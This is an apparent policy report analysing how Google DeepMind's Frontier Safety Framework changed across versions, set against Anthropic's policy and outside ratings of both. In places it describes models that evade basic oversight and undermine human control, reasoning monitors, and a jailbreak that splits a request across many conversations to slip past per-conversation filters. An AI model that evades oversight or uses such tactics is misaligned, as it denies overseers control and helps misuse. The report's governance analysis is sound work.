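In April 2026 Google added two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and differs from the CCL for those weapons mainly in the scale of harm. The other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it can understand its circumstances and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

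A model that reaches either threshold must have a residual risk assessment, which uses much the same factors as the safety case in version 3.0. A model that reaches a CCL also needs a safety case. Google releases the model externally only once the governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable.

Google changed how it handles the stealth threshold in versions 3.0 and 3.1. In version 2.0, it treated almost the same ability as a CCL and named automated monitoring as the safeguard. In version 3.0, it called the whole section illustrative and gave no criteria for acceptable risk. In version 3.1, the ability ranks below a CCL, and Google assesses it periodically. If Google finds the risk from internal use unacceptable without safeguards, it adds some, such as monitoring the model's reasoning. It can also accept the risk because it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the relevant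 harmful tendencies.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI writing in a personal capacity, praises the thresholds for bringing risks under management earlier. But the reviewer objects that Google does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, or which tests would show that a model had reached the threshold for stealth. The line between significant and severe harm determines whether a weapons-capable model needs a safety case and whether it gets a recommended security level. Google recommends security levels only for CCLs, so for a model that has reached only a TCL, it judges whether the model's security is adequate.

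### Looser and tighter wording in version 3.1

Google DeepMind removed "for example" from the conditions for acceptable risk and now says it will consider the risk of a model at a misuse CCL acceptable "if" the deployment and security conditions hold. This is a modest improvement, because readers no longer have to guess at unlisted grounds, but "if" is still weaker than "only if". The difference hardly matters for external releases, since the review process separately allows them "only after" approval. No similar requirement supports the security condition, and the alternative to the recommended level remains.

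Google widened that alternative. It can now find its security adequate "based on mitigations already in place", as well as by comparison with other models or because of the benefits of open release. As written, Google could accept whatever protection a model already had, provided it judged that protection sufficient. It may only have meant that it need not add protections where the existing ones are strong enough.

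Google also said that the specific safeguards "may be determined when a T/CCL is reached", in light of the threats at that time, because it cannot always foresee what models beyond the current frontier will need. This is a fair point about security, where attacks and defences change quickly, but it is less consistent with Google's own account of what such frameworks are for. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 describe preparing safeguard plans "in advance" as one of the frameworks' core tasks, and versions 3.0 and 3.1 call the plans "proactive". Google still draws up a response plan when a model crosses an alert threshold, which should happen before the model reaches the CCL. But the TCLs have no alert thresholds, so Google may not start choosing safeguards for them until a model already has the ability.

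Google changed its rule for internal use to cover "high-risk" deployments instead of "large-scale" ones. It defined these as uses, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research, that could enable severe threats. The rule would now cover ten engineers who let a model rewrite the software that protects its own weights, but probably not thousands of employees who use it to draft emails. The new test tracks danger better than the number of users does, but someone has to judge the risk before the rule applies.

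Google also made an exception for small private releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It may skip the tests of dangerous capabilities only if the governance function decides that the release would be acceptable even if the model had reached a TCL or CCL. For a CCL, that decision must include a safety case.

### Security Level 2+

Google's new security level starts from RAND's SL2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. Google DeepMind gave these examples of what it may include:

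- teams dedicated to insider risk;
- background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access;
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering;
- sandboxes, or isolated environments, for processing untrusted inputs;
- red-teaming that simulates well-resourced attackers, including persistent hacking groups;
- active searches for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour.

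This is the most concrete passage on security since the 2024 tables, and it covers the insider threats that RAND leaves out of SL2. The review of version 3.1 describes Google as committing to a higher standard, but Google "recommends" the level in the framework. The alternative test for adequate security also applies to this level, as it does to the others.

Google's level 2+ is meant to address attackers similar to those RAND assigns to SL3. Google's examples for the level and RAND's SL3 benchmark both include an insider threat programme and advanced red-teaming. RAND's benchmark also requires several people to authorise sensitive interactions with the weights, limits staff to software interfaces that make copying hard, and calls for two independent layers of security, none of which is among Google's examples. The new level therefore seems to offer some protection against SL3's attackers,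 but no assurance that they would probably fail.

Google did not fully update its reasoning to match. In the row for weapons, it repeats its version 3.0 argument for stopping at level 2, which is that the people such a model would help most are unlikely to pose a threat at the level of RAND's third class of attacker. But level 2+ exists largely to protect against insiders and well-resourced groups, who belong to that third class, and Google doesn't explain why protection against them should stop short of SL3.

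### The hold clause in each version

In 2024, Google said it "would" pause deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests, to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security.

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said only that its response plan "may involve" a hold until it could apply adequate safeguards. It would consider a hold if readily available safeguards might not be sufficient for the risk, whereas the 2024 clause applied whenever safeguards were not ready in time. Version 2.0 also dropped the statement of purpose.

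In version 3.0, Google removed the hold clause, the sentence about stopping. It kept the neighbouring sentence, under which it might respond to an alarm with more testing if the model was still far from a CCL. The closest remaining statement was that Google believed the review process would "reliably prevent" the deployment of models with unacceptable risks. Google dropped the word "reliably" in version 3.1. Its list of changes at the end of that version includes neither edit.

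For releases, the loss is smaller than it looks, because version 3.0 requires a governance body to approve every external release of a model at a CCL, and Google must hold the model back until it does. The 2024 clause let Google choose more precise tests instead of a hold. The approval requirement is arguably firmer, provided that the body is willing to refuse.

Google did not replace the hold on development with anything similar. It says its conditions on deployment safeguards do not apply to further development. Security is the only safeguard that affects whether development can continue. Google considers the risk of further developing a model at a CCL acceptable if the model's security has reached the recommended level or Google otherwise finds it adequate. This suggests that Google should stop training a model whose weights it cannot protect. Google said in 2024 that it would stop or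 take other steps, and in February 2025 that it might stop. Since September 2025, it has not said what it would do.

### The changes side by side

The table labels each change by its effect on the rules' wording or the range of cases they cover. A few changes made the rules narrower.

| Version | What Google changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Applied a process based on deployment level 2 to every misuse CCL | More specific and wider in scope |
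| 2.0 | Dropped the incident limit and the robustness target | Less specific |
| 2.0 | Dropped the monitoring of staff misuse | Narrower in scope |
| 2.0 | Required a review only before general availability | Narrower in scope |
| 2.0 | Recommended a RAND level for each misuse CCL | More specific |
| 2.0 | Adopted RAND's goals without its measures, and dropped its own 2024 measures | Less specific |
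| 2.0 | Changed "would" to "may" in the hold clause | Less specific |
| 3.0 | Listed factors for a safety case and a standard for the review | More specific |
| 3.0 | Allowed security below the recommended level if it judges it adequate | Less specific |
| 3.0 | Removed figures from the cyber and AI research thresholds | Less specific |
| 3.0 | Extended the review to all external and some internal deployments | Wider in scope |
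| 3.0 | Removed the hold clause | Less specific |
| 3.1 | Added TCLs and residual risk assessments | Wider in scope |
| 3.1 | Added Security Level 2+ with example measures | More specific |
| 3.1 | Removed "for example" from the conditions for acceptable risk | More specific |
| 3.1 | Allowed existing safeguards as a ground for adequate security | Less specific |
| 3.1 | Allowed itself to choose specific safeguards once a model reaches a threshold | Less specific |
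| 3.1 | Replaced "large-scale" internal deployment with a defined "high-risk" category | More specific |
| 3.1 | Allowed small private releases without capability tests | Narrower in scope |

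## The case that checkable commitments were lost

There are two arguments that Google gave up something checkable when it dropped its listed levels. The first is that Google now judges its own safeguards by a standard too vague for anyone else to apply. The second is that safeguards can fall across the industry if each developer may cite a rival's weaker safeguards to justify its own. Critics have published the second argument. They have published only parts of the first, so this report reconstructs it in full from the framework's texts.

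### The argument from self-judgement

At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. If Google promises a named level, outsiders can ask whether it has taken the measures listed there. If it promises "adequate" safeguards, they can ask only whether Google thinks its safeguards are adequate.
2. Google makes that judgement about its own product, while competing with other companies to release it.
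3. Google can settle what counts as adequate after it knows what the model can do and which safeguards are ready.
4. So Google could release a model with weak safeguards without breaking its rules, and an outsider who learned every detail of the decision could not show otherwise.

### Listed measures and adequate ones

For example, Google listed tamper-resistant workstations at security level 3 in 2024. If Google had said that a model was at that level, a legislator could have asked whether everyone with access to the raw weights worked on such a machine. Google could have refused to answer or lied, but the question has a factual answer, which an employee or a court case might reveal later.

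If a legislator asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable, Google can truthfully reply that its reviewers judged it acceptable. A leaked memo reporting that testers often got past the safeguards would embarrass the company, but it wouldn't show that Google broke a promise, because the reviewers may have seen the same results and still judged the risk acceptable.

California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. A company would risk a fine for skipping a measure it had promised, but probably not for calling its safeguards adequate on thin evidence.

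A dispute over a different promise illustrates this. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The pledge committed Google to report publicly on its models' capabilities. Because it gave no deadline, a defender of Google could reply that a late report still kept the pledge, whereas a deadline would have left little to argue about.

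The claim about "adequate" safeguards goes too far in one respect, because Google also promised a procedure. An investigator could check whether the governance function approved the safety case before the release, though nobody can check whether the approval was deserved.

Google also kept numbered levels for security, which allows a rough test of whether levels make promises more definite. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored version 3.0 on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Google received 75% for stating what its security must achieve, because it refers to RAND's levels and gives reasons for them. It received 50% for stating this in quantitative terms, and only one other company scored above zero. For quantitative targets on deployment safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, no company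 scored above 10%.

The same raters found Google's promises more definite for security, where it had kept a scale. This only weakly supports the argument, because security may be easier to specify. Stelling and colleagues point out that security teams can borrow established practice from the rest of the computer industry, while people who design safeguards against AI misuse have nothing equivalent.

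### Google as the judge of its own models

According to Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, complements its work. All of these people have a stake in Google's success. In version 3.1, Google does not identify the forum or any other body as the "governance function" that must accept the remaining risk.

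In version 2.0, published in February 2025, Google named three councils as examples of bodies that would approve its response plans: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. An outsider who wanted to know who had approved a plan could at least have asked one of them. Google removed the names in version 3.0.

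Commercial pressure can shape case-by-case decisions without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose Google's reviewers face ten launch decisions over several years in which the evidence would support either approval or refusal, and a delay would let a rival release first. Reviewers with no stake in the launches might refuse five, while Google's might approve all ten and be able to defend each approval on its own. To outsiders, this would look like ten careful reviews that all favoured launch.

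Other high-risk industries try to prevent this by separating the people who assess a risk from the people who decide whether to take it. Stelling and colleagues gave Google 11% for risk governance, compared with a median of 20% for the twelve companies and 49% for Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reached a similar view. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) found it unclear which body inside Google could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

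Even with the listed levels in 2024, Google would have chosen the level for its own model under commercial pressure. Letting Google judge itself contributes to the loss of checkable commitments only because the standard became vaguer, which gives it more room to decide in its own interest. Google does sometimes restrict releases, as when it withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public in September 2026, presumably at some commercial cost. This is evidence against the idea that its reviewers approve everything, but one case can't show how they handle close calls.

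### Choosing the standard late

Suppose Google publishes a standard in January that requires both a filter on dangerous answers and identity checks for users who ask about pathogens before it releases any model able to help with biological weapons. By June it has a model with that ability. The filter works, but the identity checks are three months behind schedule. Google must delay the release or openly change the standard. If it had waited until June to set the standard, its reviewers could have concluded that a good filter was enough.

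They may even be right, but nobody outside could tell whether they chose the filter because it was sufficient or because it was ready. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that a company that never says how much risk it will tolerate defines acceptable risk implicitly, by the safeguards it chooses. In their view, this leaves outsiders with no fixed point of comparison for noticing that the company's standards have slipped.

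Google has a partial answer. Flynn and colleagues wrote that the company applies safeguards before a model reaches a CCL, as part of its normal development. If so, Google has less to improvise when a model reaches one. But Google can apply safeguards early without telling anyone how good they must be.

A late choice could also be stricter than an early one, if the model turns out to be more dangerous than Google expected. Google could avoid most of the suspicion without going back to fixed levels. After testing the model's abilities, but before testing the safeguards, it could write down what the safeguards must achieve. Version 3.1 allows this but doesn't require it.

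The argument shows that "adequate" is hard to check. But the change lost a checkable commitment only if the 2024 levels were easier to check, and this is the weakest part of the argument because Google never assigned a level to any dangerous ability.

### When each developer can point to the other

The argument about rivals concerns the clauses that let Google consider other developers' models, both in a safety case and in deciding whether its security is adequate. It doesn't depend on the 2024 levels or on anyone using poor judgment.

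In an example with invented numbers, two developers, A and B, have models that can all give the same dangerous help. People make 1,000 attempts at misuse a year, using whichever public model has the safeguards that are easiest to get past. Each developer considers ten extra successes a year too small an increase to block a release.

| Release | Attempts that succeed | Successes a year | Increase over what was already public |
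|---|---|---|---|
| A's first model | 1% | 10 | 10 |
| B's first model | 2% | 20 | 10 |
| A's second model | 3% | 30 | 10 |
| B's second model | 4% | 40 | 10 |
| A's third model | 5% | 50 | 10 |

Neither developer approves an increase of more than ten, yet successful misuse rises fivefold because each compares its model with a baseline that its earlier release helped to lower. A fixed limit of 1% would have blocked every release after the first.

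Safeguards can weaken even if the developers allow no increase at all. If B weakens its safeguards from 1% to 5% for its own reasons, perhaps because it is short of money, A may match it. Each can then cite the other's level to justify its own, and neither has a reason under its own rules to return to 1%.

Critics have made this argument in general terms. Stelling and colleagues observe that when companies measure risk against one another, a company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the rest. A Future of Life Institute reviewer complained that, for all developers, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". The institute said this encourages a race to the bottom.

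Both criticisms need correcting as descriptions of Google's text. The reviewer's words fit version 2.0 best, because version 3.0 omits Google's general statement about depending on other developers. Stelling and colleagues treat the comparison with competitors as new in version 3.0, but version 2.0 already let Google adjust its recommended security in light of widely available models.

Google's text also doesn't instruct anyone to behave like A and B. In deployment decisions, rivals' models are one factor among several, and reviewers must still find the increase in the likelihood of severe harm acceptable. For biological and similar weapons, the threshold is measured against a world without generative AI, so a rival's release can't make a dangerous model count as harmless. But the text sets no minimum level of safeguards that Google must keep regardless of what rivals release.

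### When the comparison with a rival is sound

Google can reply that marginal risk is lower when an equally capable, less guarded model is already public. Withholding a better-guarded model may do harm if customers go to the careless developer instead. Stelling and colleagues cite a similar argument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

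The reply holds only under fairly demanding conditions. The rival's model must be as good at the dangerous task, since two models with similar general scores can differ greatly at laboratory work. The people who could misuse Google's model must be able to misuse the rival's too. The rival's model must also stay available. A company can patch or withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Finally, Google's weak safeguards must not be the reason the rival's are weak, or each company is only using the other to justify its own.

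For security the reply works in one case and fails in another. If a rival has published the weights of an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing Google's. But Google may also compare its security with the security of similar models that nobody has stolen. Suppose that a rival's model has a 10% chance of being stolen in a year, and that Google settles for the same. If the two risks are independent, the chance that thieves get at least one of the models is:

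1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

If Google had instead cut its own risk to 2%, the chance would be:

1 − 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.118

Google adds nine percentage points to the risk by matching its rival's security, but would add less than two with better security. The rival's poorly guarded model is therefore no reason for Google to guard its own poorly, as long as only the rival has that model.

Other companies have attached conditions to the same kind of clause. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in light of other developers' releases only if the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when a comparison with other developers plays a major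 part in a decision to go ahead.

A developer required to stay more protective than its rival could not have taken any of the later steps in the table. It could still become almost as lax as a careless rival, moving from 1% to 4% if the rival moved to 5%, but it would have to tell the public. Google's clause requires neither, so Google could rely on a rival's weak protections without anyone outside the company knowing.

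### Criticism of the change itself

Most published criticism of Google's changes concerns the move from version 2.0 to 3.0. Stelling and colleagues list five ways Google weakened its text there. Four are the comparison with competitors, the vaguer CCLs, the missing council names and the weaker promise to update safety cases. The fifth is that Google gave less detail about monitoring after release. In version 2.0 it said what it would draw on, such as incidents of misuse, continued testing of the safeguards and updated threat models, but in version 3.0 it wrote only "post-market monitoring".

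They acknowledge that a company can improve its internal practice while simplifying its public text, and that some edits may correct earlier mistakes. But they object that outsiders can't tell whether either has happened when a company doesn't explain its edits. They contrast Google with Anthropic, which removed a promise to pause unilaterally but published long arguments for doing so. Google did add a list of changes to version 3.1, though the list is incomplete.

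A Future of Life Institute reviewer judged that Google had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and the institute recommended that Google reverse this "backsliding". The changes to the hold clause support this judgment, though the original clause was weaker than the term "pause commitments" suggests, because it let Google run more precise tests instead of pausing. The institute made the same criticism of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the institute's index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had built a lasting replacement.

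None of these critics examined Google's switch from four deployment levels to a review. SaferAI had rated companies in October 2024, when version 1.0 was in force, but it based those ratings on research papers and other documents as well as frameworks. Comparing them with its later scores therefore can't show what the framework gained or lost in February 2025.

### Criticism of the framework as a whole

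Stein-Perlman had called version 1.0 weak and was not much happier with version 2.0. He wrote that its recommended security levels were low and that it was "not very commitment-y". He quoted passages in which Google "intends" to evaluate its most powerful models regularly, says that security levels "may be adjusted", and "aims" to tell governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to the public. But he welcomed the document's attention to deceptive alignment and to methods for controlling a model that might work against its developers.

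He also thought the section on deployment safeguards, in which Google replaced the levels with a review, might be an exception and contain firmer commitments than the rest of the document. He had disliked the original levels too, and he objects to frameworks of this kind in general. He has described every company's policy as "super weak" and advised people not to expect them to matter.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls that version "a meaningful improvement" and welcomes its clearer account of how Google manages risk. Besides the vague thresholds, its main objection is to Google's reliance on internal judgement. Google says it may involve outside parties "as needed", but not when, in what role or with what information. Google also says that staff can escalate concerns, but not who can block a deployment or what happens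 when teams disagree. For comparison, the paper cites Anthropic's promise to publish risk reports and to seek outside review of them in certain conditions. Most of the gaps it criticises already existed in 2024.

Stelling and colleagues gave version 3.0 an overall score of 20%, slightly above the median of 18%. Every company scored low, including Anthropic, which came first with 34%. Their method suits a dispute about checkability because they score only the published text and mark down wording such as "may consider". For the same reason, the scores don't measure how well Google protects its models.

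For the 2026 index, seven experts reviewed the companies, though not every expert graded every subject. They gave Google a C for its safety framework, behind Anthropic (B-) and OpenAI (C+) and just ahead of Meta (C-). They credited Google's use of RAND's levels but criticised the framework for lacking measurable thresholds, independent audit and a clear decision-maker.

Google's overall grade was also a C, with a score of 2.01 out of 4.3. In July 2025, when version 2.0 was in force, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had given it 1.76, a C-. The score rose while, according to critics, Google's commitments weakened, but it covers six subjects, including whistleblowing and present-day harms, so the rise doesn't show whether the framework improved.

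The two sets of ratings are not independent either. The institute's reviewers chose their own grades, but the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for its section on frameworks and drew on SaferAI's evidence. The agreement between the two ratings that Google sets vague thresholds and doesn't name its decision-makers is therefore weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

Stelling and colleagues think the importance of the vagueness depends on what a framework is for. Wording such as "may" and "as appropriate" leaves a company room to change its mind, which it may need while it is still learning how to manage new risks. But regulators and the public need to know what the company has promised, and this wording makes that hard to establish. The researchers judged that the frameworks they studied, including Google's, were better suited to a company's own learning than to holding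 it to account.

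## The case that case-by-case decisions make better safeguards

Google argues that the new process protects people better. That could be true even if critics are right that outsiders can now check less.

### Google's reasons

When Google DeepMind announced version 2.0, it said it had changed its approach because "all critical capabilities warrant this thorough mitigation process". Under the 2024 table, it could have reserved its most careful treatment for a few abilities. Its other reason was that the process also covers abilities that no user should be able to reach. It listed "a more consistent procedure" among the main updates.

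Those reasons explain why Google DeepMind wanted one process for every CCL, but not why it replaced levels with a process for deployment while keeping levels for security. It said a process suited the "more iterative and CCL-dependent nature of deployment mitigations". A locked-down server protects a model's weights whatever the model can do, but a filter for questions about pathogens does nothing about a model that could automate AI research. The right safeguard also depends on who is using the model, since a public chatbot needs protections that a trial with one vetted laboratory may not. Flynn and colleagues also wrote that the framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity.

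Google's last reason is that it can't know in advance what safeguards future models will need. Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, gave an example in Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). Developers had recently learned to make models more capable by letting them work longer on each question, and were starting to build agents that use tools and take on whole tasks. Lue said tests and safeguards had to change as a result. Safeguards written for a chatbot that answers questions might not cover an agent that can order laboratory supplies.

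### Whether the minimum rose

The best argument for Google compares the least that each version allowed:

1. In 2024, Google could have assigned deployment level 1 to a model at a CCL. That level asked for the industry's usual safeguards, "where appropriate", and periodic red-teaming.
2. Since 2025, every model at a misuse CCL has needed a safety case, which an internal body must accept before general release.
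3. The new process includes roughly the same safeguards and adds a written argument and a decision.
4. So the least that Google must do has risen.

The third step mostly holds. In version 2.0, Google repeated the level 1 list of safeguards almost word for word, so the safeguards didn't have to become stronger. But someone now had to explain why they were sufficient, and the reviewers had to agree.

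Suppose a team builds a filter that blocks 97% of its test prompts. At level 1, the team could stop there. To write a good safety case, it would have to ask whether its test prompts resemble what a determined attacker would try, and what the attacker could do with the 3% that get through. It might find that the 3% include questions about the hardest steps in making a weapon. But requiring a safety case raises the minimum in practice only if reviewers reject weak ones.

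The argument also leaves out what Google dropped. How much Google gained or lost for a given ability depends on which level it would have chosen under the old table.

| Level under the 2024 table | What the 2025 process added | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A safety case, and approval before general release | Little |
| 2 | Little, apart from updates to the safety case after release | The incident limit, the robustness target and the promise of a red-team test before release |
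| 3 | A procedure Google could follow | The explicit aim that nobody could reach the ability |

Google never matched the safeguard levels to its critical capability levels (CCLs), so nobody can count how many CCLs fell under each one. It would presumably have used the higher safeguard levels for the abilities that worried it most, such as help with biological weapons. If so, the minimum rose mainly for the less worrying abilities, while the most worrying ones lost their preset target.

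### How fixed lists fail

A detailed list of safeguards can become inadequate when attackers change their methods. Suppose a company promises in January that any model able to help with biological weapons will have a filter that blocks 99% of a published set of 10,000 jailbreaks. The filter meets that standard in March. In April, attackers learn to spread a request over a dozen harmless-looking conversations, and the filter misses the request because it reads one conversation at a time. The filter still blocks 99% of the published set, so the company is keeping its promise even though the model is giving dangerous help.

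The company now needs a monitor that compares an account's conversations over several weeks. The list doesn't require one, so a manager who wants only to comply has no reason to pay for it. If the monitor makes the filter unnecessary, the company must still either keep running the filter, even if it wrongly flags vaccine researchers, or rewrite its public rules.

Real defences can change within weeks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "classifier guards", separate language models that watch what users ask and what the main model answers, and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic's testers, including paid outsiders, had already found a few jailbreaks that might work. Anthropic called the guards a first step and planned to strengthen them against each new jailbreak within days to weeks, for example by training them on many model-written variations of the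 attack. Google has revised its framework about once or twice a year, which is too slow to keep up with changes like these.

Safeguard lists last longer when they name broad types of protection. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan with four layers of protection: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower but more thorough monitoring, and rapid response to jailbreaks. All four were in place when it activated the protections seven months later. As an example of the slower monitoring, the same plan described Claude 3 Haiku scanning conversations and passing suspicious ones to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had released more capable models by the time of activation, so a rule requiring the four layers would have lasted better than one requiring those two models.

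The objection that listed safeguards go out of date is weaker against Google's old deployment levels, because they listed only broad categories. Google still trains models for safety and monitors for misuse under version 3.1, so those parts of the 2024 table have not gone out of date. The objection applies better to the 2024 security table, which named specific hardware and a software standard.

A list can also require the wrong thing from the start. Experts told Anthropic that AI would add to the risk from biological and similar weapons mainly by helping with long processes that need repeated advice. Anthropic therefore concentrated on stopping "universal" jailbreaks, which reliably get past a model's safeguards, and did not aim to block single, widely available facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. A company that had to refuse a set share of questions about nerve agents could comply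 by blocking textbook facts. For cyberattacks, one answer containing a working exploit might be enough to do harm, so a defence aimed at universal jailbreaks could be too weak.

Rules can also lead developers to focus on whatever is being measured. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It said that the delay had improved the tests, and that the deadline had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. It extended the interval to six months. In one area, Anthropic had also not designed its tests to show the sixfold safety margin in its policy, because it had no way to predict such a margin with confidence. It concluded that its policy needed more flexibility.

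These rules were about testing models, not protecting them, but they show the drawback of a precise rule that turns out to be badly chosen. They also show that a precise rule makes it possible to tell when a company has missed it. Anthropic could report that it was three days late only because it had set a deadline. Google said in version 2.0 that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", which sets no deadline to miss.

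### Promising security that may be out of reach

Fixed requirements are hardest to keep where the danger is greatest. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Chris Painter (2025) discussed promises of the form "if our model can do this, then we will have that protection". Painter is policy director at METR, which advises companies on such promises. Google thanked METR for its help with version 1.0.

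Painter said there was some debate about whether a company could keep a determined state from stealing its models, or for how long. Staffing is another obstacle. Some companies have reached the frontier of AI research with fewer than 30 employees, and one person told him that strong security might mean halting research and moving the entire team to security work. Google has far more people, so staffing is less of an obstacle to keeping its own promises than to its hope that the whole industry will adopt the same levels.

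He also thought it "quite likely" that developers would feel pressure to break their own limits because a competitor had broken similar ones. A company might decide that the world already faced the danger and would be no safer if only that company stopped. Painter wanted companies to agree in advance on what they would owe the public in that situation. For example, they might have to warn the authorities, call for government action and say openly that they could no longer manage the risk adequately. He was most concerned that companies would keep pretending that they could.

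This supports Google's reluctance to guarantee a fixed level of protection against states. Painter even welcomed Google's statement in version 2.0 that its adoption of the framework might depend on other developers, because governments could then see which rules companies would accept if everyone had to follow them.

He also gave a reason to make firm promises anyway, which is that in his experience they lead companies to hire more people for security and safety. Without such promises, executives tend to see that work as useful but separate from the business. Once a company has promised not to develop a more powerful model without certain protections, its executives can see that a shortage of security engineers might delay the model. If Google chooses specific safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold, its safety teams have a weaker case for next year's budget. Google's recommended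 security levels may help with this, but it has no similar list for deployment safeguards.

Painter's view of testing supports Google's process more clearly. Companies had mostly argued that their models were safe because they couldn't do dangerous things, and he expected that inability to become harder to show. METR had written AI research tasks meant to take human experts eight hours, and models already performed about as well as those experts did in their first two hours. As models improve, companies will have to argue that they can control a capable model, which is the kind of argument a safety case is meant to provide.

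### What happened to Anthropic's detailed standard

Anthropic is a useful comparison because it wrote detailed requirements before it needed them and then had to apply them. By 2025, its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass harm. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below that threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

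The version in force at activation was already less detailed than the original. In October 2024, Anthropic had replaced some specific safeguards with standards that were "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) nevertheless asked for much more than Google's text did. For deployment, Anthropic had to:

- show through red-teaming that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently;
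- build several layers of defence;
- show that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly;
- say in advance what evidence would show that the risk remained within the accepted range.

Anthropic had to be highly protected against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. It expected this to require the work of roughly 5–10% of its employees.

On 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed its security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded all state-compromised insiders and any "sophisticated" insider, defined as someone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic therefore no longer had to show that it was highly protected against theft by the employees best placed to steal a model. It did not say in the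 policy how many employees the exclusion covered.

Anthropic argued that the main danger from weapons was that many people would get an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It thought employees added little risk because few of them could steal the model. This argument has the same weakness as Google's argument for SL2, since one thief can post the weights online for everyone. Anthropic may still have been right that jailbreaks were the more urgent problem. But because it changed the standard just before having to meet it, outsiders could not easily tell whether it had corrected a mistake or avoided a failure.

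The rest of the standard had a substantial effect. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed it. The measures included classifier guards, limits on how fast data could leave its systems, and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. Anthropic (2026) said its policy had given it an incentive to build stronger safeguards, including increasingly accurate classifiers, and that the standard had proved feasible at reasonable cost. Anthropic was judging its own policy, and nobody knows what it would have built without the standard. But it was also explaining why it was about to abandon much of that approach, so it had little reason to exaggerate the approach's success.

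Anthropic had more trouble with the levels above ASL-3, which it had left largely undefined, hoping to define them later. By 2026 it thought some of the protections it had in mind might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. It could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but said this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Instead, it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

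Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that specific lists of controls for future abilities had proved "overly rigid". Anthropic now prefers to describe what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should cover. This is close to Google's position. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that developers may differ widely on what makes a good argument, and it thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide which arguments are good enough.

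However, Anthropic kept ASL-3 as a minimum. For models that can help with known chemical and biological weapons, it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, including classifier guards "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". It can replace those guards with a different defence that is at least as strong.

Google can point out that Anthropic, which had the most developed system of levels, found it could not write useful lists for models it hadn't built yet, and changed the one list it applied just before it took effect. A year later, Google moved in the opposite direction on insiders by adding protections against them in level 2+. Critics can answer that a detailed standard led Anthropic to build better defences, and that anyone could see when and how Anthropic lowered the standard because the old and new wording were both public. Google's improvement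 on insiders also came through a named security level with listed examples. The comparison supports specific minimum standards for dangers that are already close and more flexibility for distant ones. Help with biological weapons was arguably already a close danger by the time Google replaced its deployment levels.

### Fixing the outcome and leaving the means open

Most of Google's reasons concern the choice of safeguards. Critics can accept them all and still object that a company can be flexible about its methods without being flexible about the result. A rule can fix several different things:

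| What the rule fixes | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A measure | Filter every conversation | Attackers learn to get past it |
| The strength of one defence | Testers succeed in under 0.5% of attempts | The number of attackers grows |
| An outcome | No more than one serious incident a year | The company may not notice every incident |
| A judgement | The remaining risk is acceptable | The company can decide later what that means |

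Google's old deployment level 2 fixed two of these things by calling for a limit on incidents (an outcome) and a target for robustness (the strength of the defences). In the earlier example of one tolerable incident a year, a rise from 200 to 2,000 attempts would mean tightening the target from 0.5% to 0.05%.

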